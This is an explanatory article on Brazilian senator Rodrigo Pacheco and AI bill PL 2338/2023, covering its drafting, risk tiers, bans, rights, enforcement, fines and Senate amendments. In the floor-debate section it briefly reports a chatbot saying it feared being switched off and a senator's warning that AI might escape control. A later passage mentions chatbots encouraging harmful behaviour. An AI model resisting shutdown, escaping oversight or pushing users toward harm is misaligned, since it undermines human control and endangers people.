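# Rodrigo Pacheco and Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Bill, PL 2338/2023

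## Who is Rodrigo Pacheco, and why did he propose an AI law?

Rodrigo Pacheco is a Brazilian lawyer and politician who was president of the Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress, from February 2021 to February 2025. In May 2023 he filed PL (*projeto de lei*, or "bill") 2338/2023, which would regulate artificial intelligence (AI) according to the risk of each use. The Senate rewrote the text and passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on it by early December 2026, so it is still a bill, although some papers and websites call it a law.

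Pacheco comes from Porto Velho, in the Amazonian state of Rondônia, and grew up in Minas Gerais, the south-eastern state he later represented. He practised law, sat in the Chamber of Deputies from 2015 to 2019 and entered the Senate in 2019. On 30 September 2026 he became a minister of the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the federal audit court, so he no longer has a vote on his own bill. According to Crítica's *Rodrigo Pacheco toma posse como ministro do TCU* (2026), Congress chooses six of the court's nine ministers and the president names three, and all of them may stay until they are 75. Pacheco had also been a possible Supreme Court nominee and a possible candidate for governor of Minas Gerais, but he chose not to run.

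### How a bill passes, and what a Senate president controls

A bill that starts in the Senate goes next to the Chamber for review, under Article 65 of the Constitution. If the Chamber approves it unchanged, it goes to the president of the Republic, who signs or vetoes it. If the Chamber rejects it, the bill fails. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which decides on the amendments. The roles are reversed for a bill that starts in the Chamber, so the house where a bill starts makes the final decision on any amendments.

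The Senate president decides which bills reach the floor and when. On 5 December 2024, Pacheco put his own AI bill on the agenda hours after it left committee, then agreed to postpone the vote to the following week. When one senator objected that the rules required a longer wait, Pacheco answered that agreements on the floor had often prevailed over that rule (transcript in Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). A Senate president can also set up commissions of outside experts, and the AI bill began with one.

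### The Chamber's earlier bill

Brazil's Congress already had an AI bill, PL 21/2020, filed by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck. It was a short text setting out foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and using AI. The Chamber passed it in 2021 and sent it to the Senate, where two senators had their own AI bills.

Critics thought it too weak to protect anyone. The Institute for Research on Internet and Society (IRIS), a Brazilian non-profit, warned in June 2022 that the bill could allow violations of fundamental rights and leave those responsible for AI systems unaccountable. *Marco Legal Brasileño de Inteligencia Artificial*, by IRIS researchers Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), added that the bill ignored the debate on discrimination, and pointed to the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had promulgated that January.

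Pedro Ramos, a technology lawyer, reached a similar view of PL 21/2020. In RedeGN's 2023 article *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, he praised the bill's definitions as open enough to last but found the text very broad and short on concrete proposals. He said it had little on bias or copyright, nothing on uses too dangerous to allow, and no guidance on how companies should govern their systems. He also reported a complaint from several quarters that the bill suited the big technology companies. His judgement that the bill was too light is more telling because he is a partner in a law firm with technology companies among his clients, and he later attacked the bill's replacement as too heavy.

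### The commission of jurists

On 3 February 2022 the Senate joined PL 21/2020 to the two senators' bills so that they would proceed together. On 17 February Pacheco signed Act No. 4 of 2022, which created a commission of jurists (CJSUBIA, in its Portuguese initials) to draft a single text to replace all three. Senator Eduardo Gomes had suggested the commission. He was then the AI bills' rapporteur, the legislator who reports on a bill and proposes its new wording.

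Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur. The other sixteen members included Bruno Bioni, Ana Frazão, Claudia Lima Marques, Miriam Wimmer and Danilo Doneda, a leading figure in Brazilian data protection law. Doneda died on 4 December 2022, two days before the commission submitted its report, and the members dedicated it to him, according to IDP's *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*.

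According to Cueva's summary at the last meeting, in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the commission began work on 30 March with 120 days to finish, and got another 120 in July. It held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and on 12 and 13 May, with twelve panels on topics including the definition of AI, discrimination, copyright, civil liability and the choice of a regulator. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June. More than fifty experts spoke at the hearings, and more than seventy including the seminar. The commission also took 102 written submissions from companies, public bodies, academics, civil society groups and individuals. The Senate's research staff studied AI regulation in over thirty member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. After the hearings, the members split into five working groups, each of which drafted part of the text.

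The result, delivered on 6 December 2022, was a report of more than 900 pages with a draft bill of a little over forty articles. The members agreed on it unanimously. Mendes had presented the draft five days earlier, in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), as a structure on three pillars:

- rights for every affected person, meaning anyone about whom an AI system decides, recommends or predicts, whatever the system's level of risk;
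- a grading of systems by risk, with a ban at the top;
- internal controls for the companies and public bodies that supply or use the systems, stricter where the risk is higher.

She said the draft gives weight to discrimination partly because of Brazil's inequality and structural racism. She also credited the Chamber with legislating first, and described the draft as an advance on the Chamber's bill.

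In his RedeGN article, Ramos complained that the industries that use AI had taken very little part in the commission's debates. He wanted the Senate to hear from farming, car making, energy and medical equipment, as well as from small firms and journalists. He also asked for hearings outside Brasília that included community leaders and not only "specialists in digital law". His complaint about specialists fairly describes the commission's membership, since Pacheco himself called the members experts in civil and digital law. It is less fair to the consultation, which accepted written comments from anyone, though open calls of this kind tend to reach people who already follow the subject.

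His other complaint was that the jurists had copied Europe. Like their draft, the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, sorts systems by risk, bans a few uses and puts heavy duties on others. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) also counts Brazil among the countries that modelled their bills on the Act. All three bans in the Brazilian draft also appear in the European law.

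### The text Pacheco filed

The commission had been asked to write a substitute text to replace the pending bills, and the Senate attached its report to their files (Senado Federal, 2022). Pacheco instead filed the draft in May 2023 as a new bill of his own, PL 2338/2023. Whether or not he intended it, this gave the Senate the last word on changes to the bill, because it began there. If the Senate had rewritten PL 21/2020, which began in the Chamber, the Chamber would have had the last word.

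As filed, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) requires every supplier to assess a system's risk before putting it on the market. It bans three kinds of system as excessive-risk: those that use subliminal techniques to push people into harmful behaviour, those that exploit the weaknesses of groups such as children or disabled people, and those the state uses to score citizens on their conduct and decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets goods and services. Fourteen areas of use count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, policing and border control, and the regulator may add others. People affected by a system may ask for an explanation, which is due within fifteen days (extendable once). They may also contest a decision that significantly affects them and ask for a human to review it. The supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk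 system must pay for the damage it causes, even without fault, in proportion to its part in the harm. For any other system, the supplier or operator must prove it was not at fault to avoid liability. Fines can reach R$50 million per infraction.

Ramos objected that a list of high-risk uses written into law quickly becomes outdated. Mendes had defended the closed list, arguing that companies need to know in advance whether they are on it. The regulator's power to extend the list answers part of Ramos's objection, but the article that grants this power covers only identifying new cases, with no procedure for removing old ones.

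Pacheco seems to have written very little of the bill himself. In its written justification, he thanks the jurists for sharing "the final text, which I now present". The definition of an AI system, the twelve principles and the six basic rights that Mendes read out on 1 December 2022 reappear in the bill in nearly the same words. *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a short presentation on the bill by the Câmara dos Deputados, also traces the base text to the experts of 2022.

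Pacheco's role was political. He set up the commission and put his name and office behind its draft. In August 2023 he also obtained a temporary Senate committee on AI (CTIA) to examine the draft, a request Gomes noted in a document for that committee. He had worked this way before. Two tax-procedure bills of 2022 that carry his name also came from a commission of jurists, and his law on football companies grew out of a study by two lawyers. Senator Magno Malta was being courteous when he told Pacheco in December 2024 that Pacheco had written the AI bill himself. In the Brazilian Congress, formal authorship means that a legislator has signed and filed a text.

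### What Pacheco has said about AI

That same justification, his fullest statement on the subject, gives the bill two aims. One is to protect people whose daily lives AI systems already affect, for example by shaping which advertising they see and their chances of getting a loan or a public benefit. The other is to give companies predictable rules, so that they have the legal certainty to invest. Pacheco starts from the premise that there is no "trade-off" between fundamental rights and economic development. He also writes that data should circulate as a common good for training AI systems, without harming copyright holders. The bill as filed therefore allows text and data mining by research institutions, journalists, museums, archives and libraries, and by others on stricter conditions.

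It is hard to tell how far these ideas are Pacheco's own. At the commission's last meeting, five months earlier, Bioni had said that the draft demystified supposed trade-offs and put at its centre "the most vulnerable link", the person automated decisions affect daily, in credit or in public policy. The justification makes the same argument, with the same phrase and two examples, so it is safest to read the justification as a position that Pacheco adopted and signed.

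This premise is also what the bill's critics dispute most. Ramos accepts that good regulation can serve both innovation and welfare, but argues that a law full of specific duties and large fines may strengthen the giants, because they can afford compliance staff and smaller rivals cannot. The filed text partly addresses this concern by letting the regulator set lighter requirements for small firms and start-ups, and by providing for a "sandbox", a supervised space for trying out new products. Whether the law would still favour the giants depends on compliance costs that nobody had measured when the bill was filed.

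Pacheco's remarks to the press were shorter and mostly about urgency. On 22 January 2024, Correio Braziliense's *IA ganha destaque no debate do Congresso* (2024) reported that he had promised a Senate vote by April so that controls on AI could first apply in that October's municipal elections. The bill as filed could not have done this, because it contains no article on elections or disinformation and would take effect only a year after publication. Even a law published in April 2024 would have come into force after the elections.

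In April 2024, discussing a separate bill on digital platforms that the Senate had passed in 2020, Pacheco said that rules for platforms were "not censorship" but a way to prevent an indiscriminate "capture of minds" and the spread of disinformation, hatred and attacks on institutions (Craide, 2024). He said platforms had a "civic role" and should not let their services become a free-for-all. These are his clearest remarks on big technology companies, and they concern what the companies publish and amplify. Whether AI rules should also cover this became one of the main disputes over his own bill.

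By July 2024 the April deadline had passed, and Pacheco was pressing for a vote before the mid-year recess. He quipped that only "human stupidity" was more dangerous than AI, and said AI was a very sensitive matter that had to be regulated (Congresso em Foco, *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial para depois das eleições*). He did not say which dangers he had in mind.

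A search found no statement by Pacheco on catastrophic risk or on people losing control of AI. Two other senators raised the subject in the floor debate of 5 December 2024. Senator Dr. Hiran warned that some systems might soon surpass human intelligence and escape control, and Esperidião Amin told the story of a Google engineer whose chatbot had said it feared being switched off. Pacheco, who was chairing the session, kept to the timetable. Two clauses in the filed text, both from the jurists' work, come closest to the subject. One makes preventing "systemic risks", including unforeseen effects, a general principle. The other concerns the algorithmic impact assessment, which documents a high-risk system's dangers to people's rights and the measures against them. Where harm could be irreversible, the assessment must take even incomplete or speculative evidence into account.

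No statement by Pacheco on AI and national sovereignty was found either. It was the jurists who discussed Brazil's place in the world. One of them, Filipe Medon, hoped the country would become a reference for the global South.

At a press conference on 20 December 2024, ten days after the Senate vote, Pacheco listed the AI bill among the achievements of his four years as Senate president, along with the tax reform and the carbon market. "I am the author of the Artificial Intelligence bill," he said, according to a Senate news agency report carried by O Mundo Diplomático (2024). No later public remark by him about AI is known, either from his last twenty months as a senator or from his first weeks at the audit court.

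## What does the bill prohibit, and what does it require?

By the time Pacheco claimed authorship in December 2024, the Senate had rewritten the bill. According to Senado Federal's record of the proceedings, the Senate attached a revised version to the file on 19 December and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Senate text (Senado Federal, 2024) has eighty articles and still grades systems by risk, as the jurists' draft and the EU's AI Act do.

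As a running example, suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview.

### What the bill covers

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data or information it receives, how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. The EU definition is almost the same. The ranking tool qualifies because it infers from a CV how to score the applicant, but a filter that discards everyone without a driving licence probably does not, since it involves no inference.

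Article 1 leaves four things outside the bill:

- private, non-economic use by an individual;
- systems developed and used solely for national defence;
- research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service;
- services that only store or transport data for AI systems.

The research exclusion does not cover testing in real conditions. The software company could train its tool on old CVs without following the bill, though data protection and copyright law would still apply. Once it tried the tool on real applicants, the bill would apply too. The EU Act has similar exclusions for private use, defence and pre-release research. Câmara dos Deputados also lists online content moderation among the Brazilian exclusions, because Article 77 reserves that subject for a separate law.

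The duties fall on developers, distributors and deployers (*aplicadores*), who use a system in their own name or for their own benefit. Under Article 18, a deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes a developer. If the supermarket turned a general document sorter into a hiring tool, it would take on the developer's duties. Some senators wanted to drop this rule, but Gomes refused in his report of early December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.

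The bill's reach outside Brazil is less clear. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison with the EU by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, describes a rule covering any company whose systems have effects in Brazil, wherever it is based. The EU Act has a roughly similar rule. But the Senate text has no article setting out such a test, and refers only to developing, implementing and using AI "in Brazil".

### Who decides how risky a system is

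Under Article 12, a company may do a preliminary assessment of its system's risk level before releasing or using it. The filed text made the assessment compulsory. Gomes explained that the Senate had turned it into good practice out of respect for economic freedom. A company that does the assessment may get milder sanctions later and priority if it seeks certification. Article 29 still requires the assessment for developers of general-purpose and generative AI.

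Skipping the assessment does not lower a system's risk level. The ranking tool is high-risk because hiring is on the bill's list, whether or not the software company has assessed it. Regulators can also ask for an assessment, and can reclassify a system after hearing from the company. But a company that never checks may not realise it has any duties, and the regulator may not find out either.

In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than fifty civil society groups, asked the Chamber to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again. It argued that this would not hold back innovation, since the bill does not cover research before release. The Senate text is also inconsistent. Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system to share its preliminary assessment with the regulator, but Article 12 allows the developer not to have one.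 The EU Act also leaves the first classification to companies, but a company that claims an exemption from the high-risk list must document its reasons.

### What the bill prohibits

The filed text had three bans. Article 13 of the Senate text has seven, and prohibits developing, implementing or using:

- systems meant to induce behaviour in a way that harms people's health, safety or other fundamental rights;
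- systems meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities with the same result;
- systems meant to assess personality, characteristics or past behaviour in order to estimate the risk that someone will offend or reoffend;
- systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, or to make it easier to create;
- universal scoring of citizens by public bodies to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets goods, services or public policies;
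- autonomous weapons;
- remote biometric identification in real time in public spaces, with exceptions.

The first four bans depend on purpose. Coalizão Direitos na Rede objected that intention is hard to prove, and that an image generator capable of making abuse material would escape the ban if nobody had built it for that. The same article of the bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to take measures against banned uses of their systems. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, read the first ban more broadly, as covering chatbots that imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour. They cite the death of a 14-year-old American who had used one compulsively. Whether they are right depends on whether a company must intend the harm or only the behaviour that leads to it, which the wording leaves open.

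**Crime prediction.** This ban extends beyond the police. If the supermarket used a personality test to score how likely each applicant was to steal, the tool would be banned. But Article 14 classifies administrative authorities' use of profiling to predict offences as only high-risk, though it looks like much the same activity. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants to move that use to the list of bans. The EU Act handles the overlap by banning predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. The Brazilian ban has no such qualifier, so a regulator or court would have to decide which uses are banned and which are high-risk.

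**Biometric identification.** The main example is live facial recognition. Article 13 allows it in four situations:

- in a criminal investigation or trial, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof, and an offence that is not minor;
- to find victims or missing people, or where there is a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
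- to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

The last exception is the widest, because finding people with outstanding warrants means checking every face that passes the camera. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants a complete ban on police use. It argues that the exceptions would legalise much of what Brazilian police already do, without a stated risk level or governance rules for those uses. The complaint about governance is overstated, since Article 23 requires an algorithmic impact assessment before public authorities use biometric identification, and Article 13 requires the responsible official to review what the system infers. The EU exceptions are nonetheless narrower, because police there may look for suspects only in listed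 serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and normally need prior authorisation for each use.

Article 13 bans autonomous weapons, which Article 4 defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 1 greatly narrows this ban by excluding from the whole bill any weapon that the armed forces develop and use solely for national defence. The ban would still cover an autonomous armed drone for the police or a private security firm, and probably a weapon designed for both military and police use. It is less clear whether the ban covers exports to a foreign army, because the text does not specify whose national defence counts.

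Data Privacy Brasil (2025), the organisation for which Zanatta and Rielli wrote, proposed making the defence exclusion subject to due process and to the bill's principles. Even with that change, the weapons ban would not clearly apply to the military, because the ban is not one of the principles. The EU Act also excludes military systems, and its list of prohibited practices does not mention weapons.

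### Which uses are high-risk

Article 14 lists twelve areas, two fewer than the filed text:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity;
- student admissions, assessment and monitoring;
- recruitment, promotion, dismissal and management of workers;
- access to essential public and private services, including welfare benefits;
- priority of calls to emergency services;
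- help for judges in investigating facts and applying the law;
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces;
- help with medical diagnosis and procedures;
- police searches of large data sets for patterns and behavioural profiles;
- assessment of evidence and prediction of offences by administrative authorities;
- emotion recognition from biometric data;
- immigration and border control.

Vehicles and medical tools are on the list only if they pose a significant risk to people's physical integrity (or mental integrity, for medical tools). A system is also exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the result. Software that converts every CV into the same format would be exempt, but the ranking tool would not, because its scores influence who gets an interview.

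Most of the high-risk list also appears in the EU Act. Credit scoring is high-risk in the EU and was on the list in the filed text, but the Senate text omits it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants it restored, citing studies that show a high risk of unfair discrimination. Emotion recognition is high-risk under the Brazilian bill, while the EU bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Under the bill, the supermarket could therefore add a system that infers applicants' emotions in video interviews, provided it met the high-risk duties.

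Article 15 lets regulators add a use to the high-risk list if it meets at least one of ten criteria. These include discrimination, effects on vulnerable groups, how reversible the harm is, and how hard the system is to explain or audit. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis before a use is added, and the regulator must provide a transition period. Gomes defended the open list partly by arguing that a closed one would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were missing from it.

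Sector regulators may also list uses within the twelve areas that are *not* high-risk. This answers much of Ramos's objection that the list would become outdated. The power to add uses covers only the high-risk list, so a new ban would need a new law.

### What affected people can demand

Article 5 gives every affected person three rights, whatever the level of risk. They may know that they are dealing with an AI system, they keep their rights to privacy and data protection, and they are entitled to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination and to the correction of biased results. Article 6 adds three more where the system is high-risk:

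- an explanation of the decision, recommendation or prediction;
- the chance to contest it and ask for a review;
- review by a human, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

A rejected applicant could therefore ask why the tool had ranked her low, argue that it had misread a career break, and ask for a person to look at her CV. The explanation would have to be free and in simple language. If these requests failed, Article 11 would let her go to the regulator or to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

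These rights are limited by trade secrets, so she could not insist on seeing the scoring formula. The fifteen-day deadline in the filed text has become a "reasonable" period, with the details left to regulation. Under Article 8, a company need not provide human supervision if it can show that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then find an effective alternative. The reach of this exception would depend largely on how strictly the regulator read "disproportionate", since an employer with 50,000 applicants could argue that supervision on that scale was too costly.

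Barbieri Advogados consider the chapter on rights the bill's most distinctive feature, because the EU Act mainly regulates companies and leaves individual rights to data protection law. The difference is smaller than this suggests, since the EU Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The Brazilian bill goes further by putting a set of rights in one place, including contestation and human review as well as explanation.

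### The algorithmic impact assessment

Companies that develop or deploy high-risk systems must keep records, test for accuracy and safety, and take measures against discriminatory bias (Article 18). Their largest task is the algorithmic impact assessment (Articles 25 to 28).

The developer or deployer that puts the system on the market must do the assessment, according to its role. It must do so before release and update the assessment throughout the system's life, at least whenever the system changes significantly. The assessment must at least describe the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The developer shares the assessment with the sector regulator. The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets, and Article 44 creates a public database for these documents.

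The software company might find that the ranking tool, trained on past hiring decisions, marks women down for career breaks. The company would record this, change the model or its training data, test whether the gap had closed, and publish its conclusions. If the supermarket later noticed that the tool was rejecting older applicants for no good reason, it would have to tell the regulator and the software company at once. It is uncertain whether the supermarket also owes an assessment, because Article 25 refers to deployers that put a system on the market, but also to cases where the *use* is high-risk.

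Article 23 sets a stricter rule for public bodies, which must stop using a system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment identifies. The rule also applies to companies that run public services, but no equivalent provision covers ordinary private employers.

The EU Act divides these duties differently. It requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and show that their products conform to the rules. It requires a separate assessment of fundamental rights mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users in credit and insurance, so a supermarket using a hiring tool in the EU would not normally have to do one.

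### Who enforces the bill

Article 45 authorises the executive to set up the SIA and names the ANPD as its coordinator. The other members are the sector regulators, a council for cooperation between regulators (CRIA) and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). Zanatta and Rielli give the telecoms, health, aviation and electricity agencies and the Central Bank as examples of sector regulators.

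The ANPD issues general rules, for example on how to carry out impact assessments and report serious incidents. Each sector regulator, which does not answer to the ANPD, writes the specific rules for its own field, inspects companies and punishes breaches. Where no sector regulator exists, Article 47 gives the ANPD full powers. The ANPD would therefore probably regulate the ranking tool, unless the government named a labour authority as a sector regulator.

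Zanatta and Rielli exaggerate the difference between this and the EU model, which they describe as centralised around the European Commission's AI Office. Barbieri Advogados point out that the EU also relies on national authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems. Brazil's more pressing problem may be the ANPD's capacity. The agency began work in 2020 and, by the firm's account, imposed its first significant sanction only in 2023. It is also unclear whether the constitution allows Congress to give the ANPD these duties on its own initiative. Because of this doubt, the government proposed a separate bill to create the SIA. Marques Junior (2025) submitted that bill to a lawyers' institute for an opinion.

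### Fines and other sanctions

Under Article 50, regulators can warn a company, fine it, publicise the breach, exclude it from sandboxes for up to five years, suspend the system, or forbid it to process certain databases. For an excessive-risk system, a company faces at least a fine and a suspension of its activities. Public bodies can face any of these sanctions except a fine.

The fine cannot exceed R$50 million per infraction. For private companies, it also cannot exceed 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes, so the lower limit applies. Loeser e Hadad Advogados' *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024) similarly describes a fine of up to R$50 million, depending on the group's revenue.

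A software company with revenue of R$3 million could pay at most R$60,000 for one infraction. For a supermarket group with revenue of R$10 billion, 2% would be R$200 million, so the R$50 million cap applies, and the fine is at most 0.5% of revenue. Above R$2.5 billion, where the cap begins to apply, the larger the group, the smaller its maximum fine as a share of revenue. This gives some support to Ramos's worry that the law would burden the largest companies less, though fines for several infractions can add up and a suspension could cost a large company far more than a fine.

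The EU sets its highest fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and for large companies the higher figure is the limit. A company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a prohibited practice. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

Under Article 80, the bans would apply 180 days after publication, but the article on sanctions, like most of the bill, would apply only after 730 days. For about eighteen months in between, regulators could not use the bill's fines against a banned system. The EU had a similar gap of about six months in 2025.

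### Sandboxes and small firms

Articles 55 to 57 require the ANPD and the sector regulators to promote regulatory sandboxes, which run for a limited time before a system's release. A regulator may suspend its own rules for participants, who remain liable for any harm to others. Small firms, start-ups and research institutions get priority access. The EU Act also provides for sandboxes, with similar priority for small firms, and the ANPD already runs one.

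Article 67 also tells sector regulators to set different criteria for small firms and start-ups that promote the national technology industry. The regulators must consider the effect on competition, the number of users and the kind of business. Other articles allow simpler assessments and explanations. The bill sets no size below which a company is automatically exempt, so a small software company cannot know how much relief it will get until the regulators write their rules. Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts a lighter preliminary assessment for small firms but wants the full high-risk duties to apply to them. It argues that large groups could otherwise leave risky development to start-ups and buy them afterwards.

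### Who pays for harm

The Senate text drops the filed text's rule of liability without fault for high-risk systems. Article 35 applies the Consumer Defence Code to consumer cases, and that code generally holds businesses liable for defective products and services without proof of fault. Article 36 applies the Civil Code to other cases, which usually requires fault but makes an exception for activities that are risky by nature. Judges must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, so they could still hold the maker of a high-risk system liable without fault. Barbieri Advogados call the result ambiguous and expect the Chamber to revisit it.

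Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. A rejected job applicant is not obviously a consumer, so she would probably sue under the Civil Code. She could hardly show from outside how the tool had scored thousands of CVs, so the supermarket or the software company might have to prove that it had not discriminated against her. The EU Act leaves compensation claims to other EU and national law.

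## How did the Senate change the bill before passing it?

The Senate AI committee (CTIA), which had the bill from August 2023 until 5 December 2024, developed most of the Senate text. Carlos Viana, a senator for Minas Gerais like Pacheco, chaired the committee. Gomes, the rapporteur, belongs to the Liberal Party, the main opposition party and the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, so critics on the right were negotiating with a senator from their own political side.

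The committee began with hearings, whose speakers in October and November 2023 included newspaper publishers, industry bodies, a federal judge, a European Commission official and an indigenous leader, according to the Senate's record for Pacheco's bill. That November, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a complete alternative text. In February 2024, the Senate presidency sent ten AI bills to the committee as one package, and Gomes began work on a single text to replace them.

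### Seven versions in eight months

- **24 April 2024:** Gomes released a preliminary text for comment.
- **7 June:** He filed his first formal report. The committee cancelled the meeting called for 12 June.
- **18 June:** He filed a second report. Senators asked for time to study it and approved more hearings.
- **4 July:** He read out a third version, a day after the last of three hearings. On 9 July the committee postponed its decision.
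- **28 November:** A fourth report made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary.
- **3 December:** A revised text took social media algorithms off the high-risk list. The committee postponed its vote again.
- **5 December:** Gomes made further concessions on free expression, and the committee approved the text.

The longest gap, from July to November, had several causes. Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator, had formally asked for a delay, and Viana wanted to wait until after October's municipal elections. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and resistance from the right, for the committee's failure to vote. The only hearing in those months, on 4 September, was about self-regulation, and its speakers included a vice-president of an American technology trade association and a lawyer for the CNI.

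Gomes told the committee that by 28 November it had worked for 470 days, obtained five extensions and received more than 2,000 pages of contributions (Senado Federal transcript). Senators then filed another 49 amendments in five days.

Pacheco mostly kept the bill moving. Viana credited him with personally working for a consensus at several points, and Gomes discussed the timetable with him and the party leaders. On 5 December, Pacheco put the bill on the floor agenda and senators approved urgent treatment for it. On 10 December, party leaders asked for a special session to debate the bill, but the Senate voted on it that day.

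The vote was symbolic, meaning the chair declared the result without recording how each senator voted. Congresso em Foco names Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão as senators who stated their opposition, and the Senate's own record also lists Magno Malta, so accounts that call the vote unanimous are wrong. The Senate rejected 31 floor amendments, and senators withdrew another 14. The Liberal Party and President Lula's Workers' Party both dropped their requests for separate votes on disputed points. The Senate also shelved the seven other bills still in the package, including the Chamber's PL 21/2020.

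### What each side obtained

Industry gained the most in the committee's last weeks. Besides agreeing to the voluntary risk assessment, Gomes dropped a requirement that companies appoint an officer responsible for AI. He also removed large-scale use as a criterion for high risk, because most AI systems train on large amounts of data and the criterion could have covered too many of them. He refused to give business confederations seats in the SIA, which he said was for coordinating public bodies.

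These changes won over at least part of the opposition. Just before the vote planned for 3 December, Brasil de Fato still listed the CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. Two days later, at the committee's final meeting, Gomes thanked the banking federation and São Paulo's industry federation for their support and said that the CNI had indicated "convergence" with the text, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

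On policing, Gomes took a middle position. Senator Mecias de Jesus, of the right-wing Republicanos party, proposed deleting the restrictions on live facial recognition and exempting public bodies from duties that might hamper investigations. Gomes rejected these proposals, which appear in a committee report published by Senado Federal. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five allied groups, including a campaign against police facial recognition, sent him their own proposals in May. They did not get a complete ban, but they kept the open list of high-risk uses.

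Workers' Party senators wanted an explicit guarantee of human review before an automated system could discipline or dismiss a worker. Humberto Costa gave the example of app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why. Gomes rejected the amendments, saying that the text already set minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the policy. The rejection matters less because the bill treats such systems as high-risk, which already gives workers a right to human review.

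### Social media algorithms

The 28 November text still classed internet services' AI systems as high-risk, which would have put services such as Google and Facebook under the high-risk duties. According to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*, this classification was the technology companies' main concern and the target of intense lobbying.

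Gomes dropped the item on 3 December, calling it too generic and a possible threat to free expression. He kept a related clause that let regulators consider risks to "information integrity" and the democratic process when adding new high-risk uses. He defended the clause by citing work by the United Nations, Unesco and the G20. On 5 December he removed that clause too. He also deleted Article 31, which had required generative AI developers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information.

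Marcos Rogério had asked for all of this. He argued that nobody could be trusted to decide which information was reliable or consistent, and that the clause might create a "ministry of truth". His amendment also became Article 77, which leaves to a separate law any rules on online content that may affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. In his justification, he argued that any restriction on online speech should have a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate, the usual test in human rights law.

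Costa replied that the dispute was artificial. He argued that the bill dealt with those who build AI systems, and that anyone who asks such a system for an article should be able to expect accurate information. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, also objected to the amendments but deferred the argument to the floor debate.

The free-speech objection is weaker against the high-risk listing than against the clause on information integrity, which might have led a regulator to judge what is true. Listing recommendation algorithms would have required companies to study and document the algorithms' effects, but not to remove posts. Article 77 also makes the change hard to reverse. Regulators can normally add uses to the high-risk list, but they would probably need a new law to add recommendation algorithms.

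### Copyright

The filed text allowed text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, on fairly generous terms and gave creators no right to payment. The Senate text has a section on copyright, Articles 62 to 66. IAB (2026), a Brazilian lawyers' institute, notes that it covers every stage from mining and training to testing and application. If a company trained a music generator on Brazilian songs, the rules would work as follows:

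1. **Disclosure.** Under Article 62, the company would publish a summary of the protected works it had used on an accessible website, subject to trade secrets.
2. **Refusal.** Under Article 64, a songwriter could forbid the use of her songs. If she did so after training, the company could still owe damages for the earlier use.
3. **Payment.** Under Article 65, the company would have to pay for the songs it used. Rights holders could negotiate directly or through a collective body, and could also license their work for free. The bill sets no tariff. The price should be reasonable and proportionate, and reflect factors such as the company's size and whether its output competes with the original songs.

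Foreign rights holders living abroad would be paid only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent protection. Article 66 separately protects people's image and voice.

Article 63 makes an exception for research bodies, educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries. They may mine works to research and develop AI if they have lawful access and no commercial purpose, use no more than they need, and do not harm the owners' economic interests. The exception in the bill as filed also covered journalism, and according to some press reports it still does. But journalism is missing from the wording Schirru quotes in *Audiência Pública*, a presentation to a hearing on copyright and the bill, where he adds the question "and journalism?" Under that wording, a newspaper that wanted to mine other publishers' archives would need another legal basis.

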